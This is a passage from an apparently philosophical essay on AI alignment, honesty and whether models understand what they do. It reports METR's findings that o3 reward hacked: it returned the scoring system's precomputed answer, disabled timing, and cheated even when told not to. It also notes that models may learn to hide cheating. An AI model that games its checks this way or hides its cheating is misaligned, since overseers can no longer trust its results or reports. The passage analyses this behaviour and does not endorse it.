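*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, describes clear cases of reward hacking by OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scoring system compared the program's output with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer the scoring system had already computed and returned it without calculating anything itself. The program also disabled part of the timing, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, o3 answered "no" every time.

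Clearer instructions barely helped. In another task, o3 still planned to cheat in most attempts after being told to use the intended method or not to cheat. It cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. Cheating occurred in only 0.7% of runs across one large set of tasks, but on one research task o3 eventually cheated in every run.

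METR contrasts this with older systems, such as one that played a boat-racing game without knowing what its designers wanted. Ignorance could explain those systems' cheating, but it mostly can't explain o3's. However, on some tasks o3 reliably said that its cheating was what users intended, and it may have treated others as games in which exploiting loopholes is allowed.

The finding also doesn't prove that o3 represented the user's intention while it was cheating. Queloz and Beckmann argue that a model may use separate mechanisms to explain a task and to carry it out, as when Claude adds by one method and describes another. So the mechanism that recognised the cheating may have become active only when somebody asked about it.

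This is a problem for their own definition, under which a model understands what it is doing only if sound circuitry controls its output. By that definition, o3 seems to understand the task of judging whether a plan fits the user's intention, but not the task of doing what the user intends, because whatever represents the intention doesn't control what o3 does. The definition therefore counts a lack of motivation as a lack of understanding. A doctor who only wants to know whether to trust an answer may not need to distinguish the two, but a developer needs to know which one to fix.

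In 2026, Smolin and Wilder found that some weaker models seemed to have a consistent estimate of a risk but didn't reliably apply the decision threshold in their instructions. This gap looks more like a lack of skill, and the most capable models were much more consistent across equivalent instructions. Cheating doesn't necessarily become less common as models become more capable. METR's impression was that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models.

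The same distinction limits what honesty can achieve. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) reports that Laskowski holds that honest AI systems are aligned, and that Bengio and others propose honesty as the key property for making powerful AI safe. The paper objects that honesty is only one desirable value among many. For example, o3 often described its cheating openly and went ahead anyway. Its openness was still useful because it made the cheating easier to find. METR warns that developers who penalise only the cheating they detect may teach models to hide it, and a model that understands people well would be better at hiding it.

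Some developers might therefore want a model to understand less. Benson-Tilsen considers a plan to delete whatever a reporter identifies as knowledge of how people work and how to manipulate them. But the model might then develop the same ideas again in a form the reporter is less likely to recognise.

### What each argument needs

The arguments differ in how much of a theory they call for.

| Argument about | What it needs an account of | Does it need a theory of understanding? |
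|---|---|---|
| Reports | Belief, including the beliefs of a system with something to hide | No, since a system can hold a fact without understanding it |
| Goals | Reference, and which concept steers the system's choices | No, though a system that understands requests makes goals easier to state |
| Honesty | Belief and goals | No |
| New cases | Generalisation, meaning which new cases past success carries over to | Only in part, and only for the task in question |
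| Heavy optimisation | Whichever concept someone optimises for | Yes, if that concept is understanding |

Mitchell makes the stronger claim that without a better understanding of intelligence "we cannot even define the problem" of alignment. Friedl and colleagues' work counts against this, at least for one part of the problem, because they defined honest reporting precisely enough to prove a theorem about it.

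A fuller theory is needed when understanding itself is the target. Suppose a company rewards an AI tutor for how well its pupils understand chemistry, and measures this by their exam results. The tutor could raise the results by drilling pupils on likely questions. If the company also rewarded clear explanations from pupils, the tutor could have them memorise explanations. Each time, the company would have to say more exactly what the pupils still lacked, as with the child who can recite the electrician's sentence.
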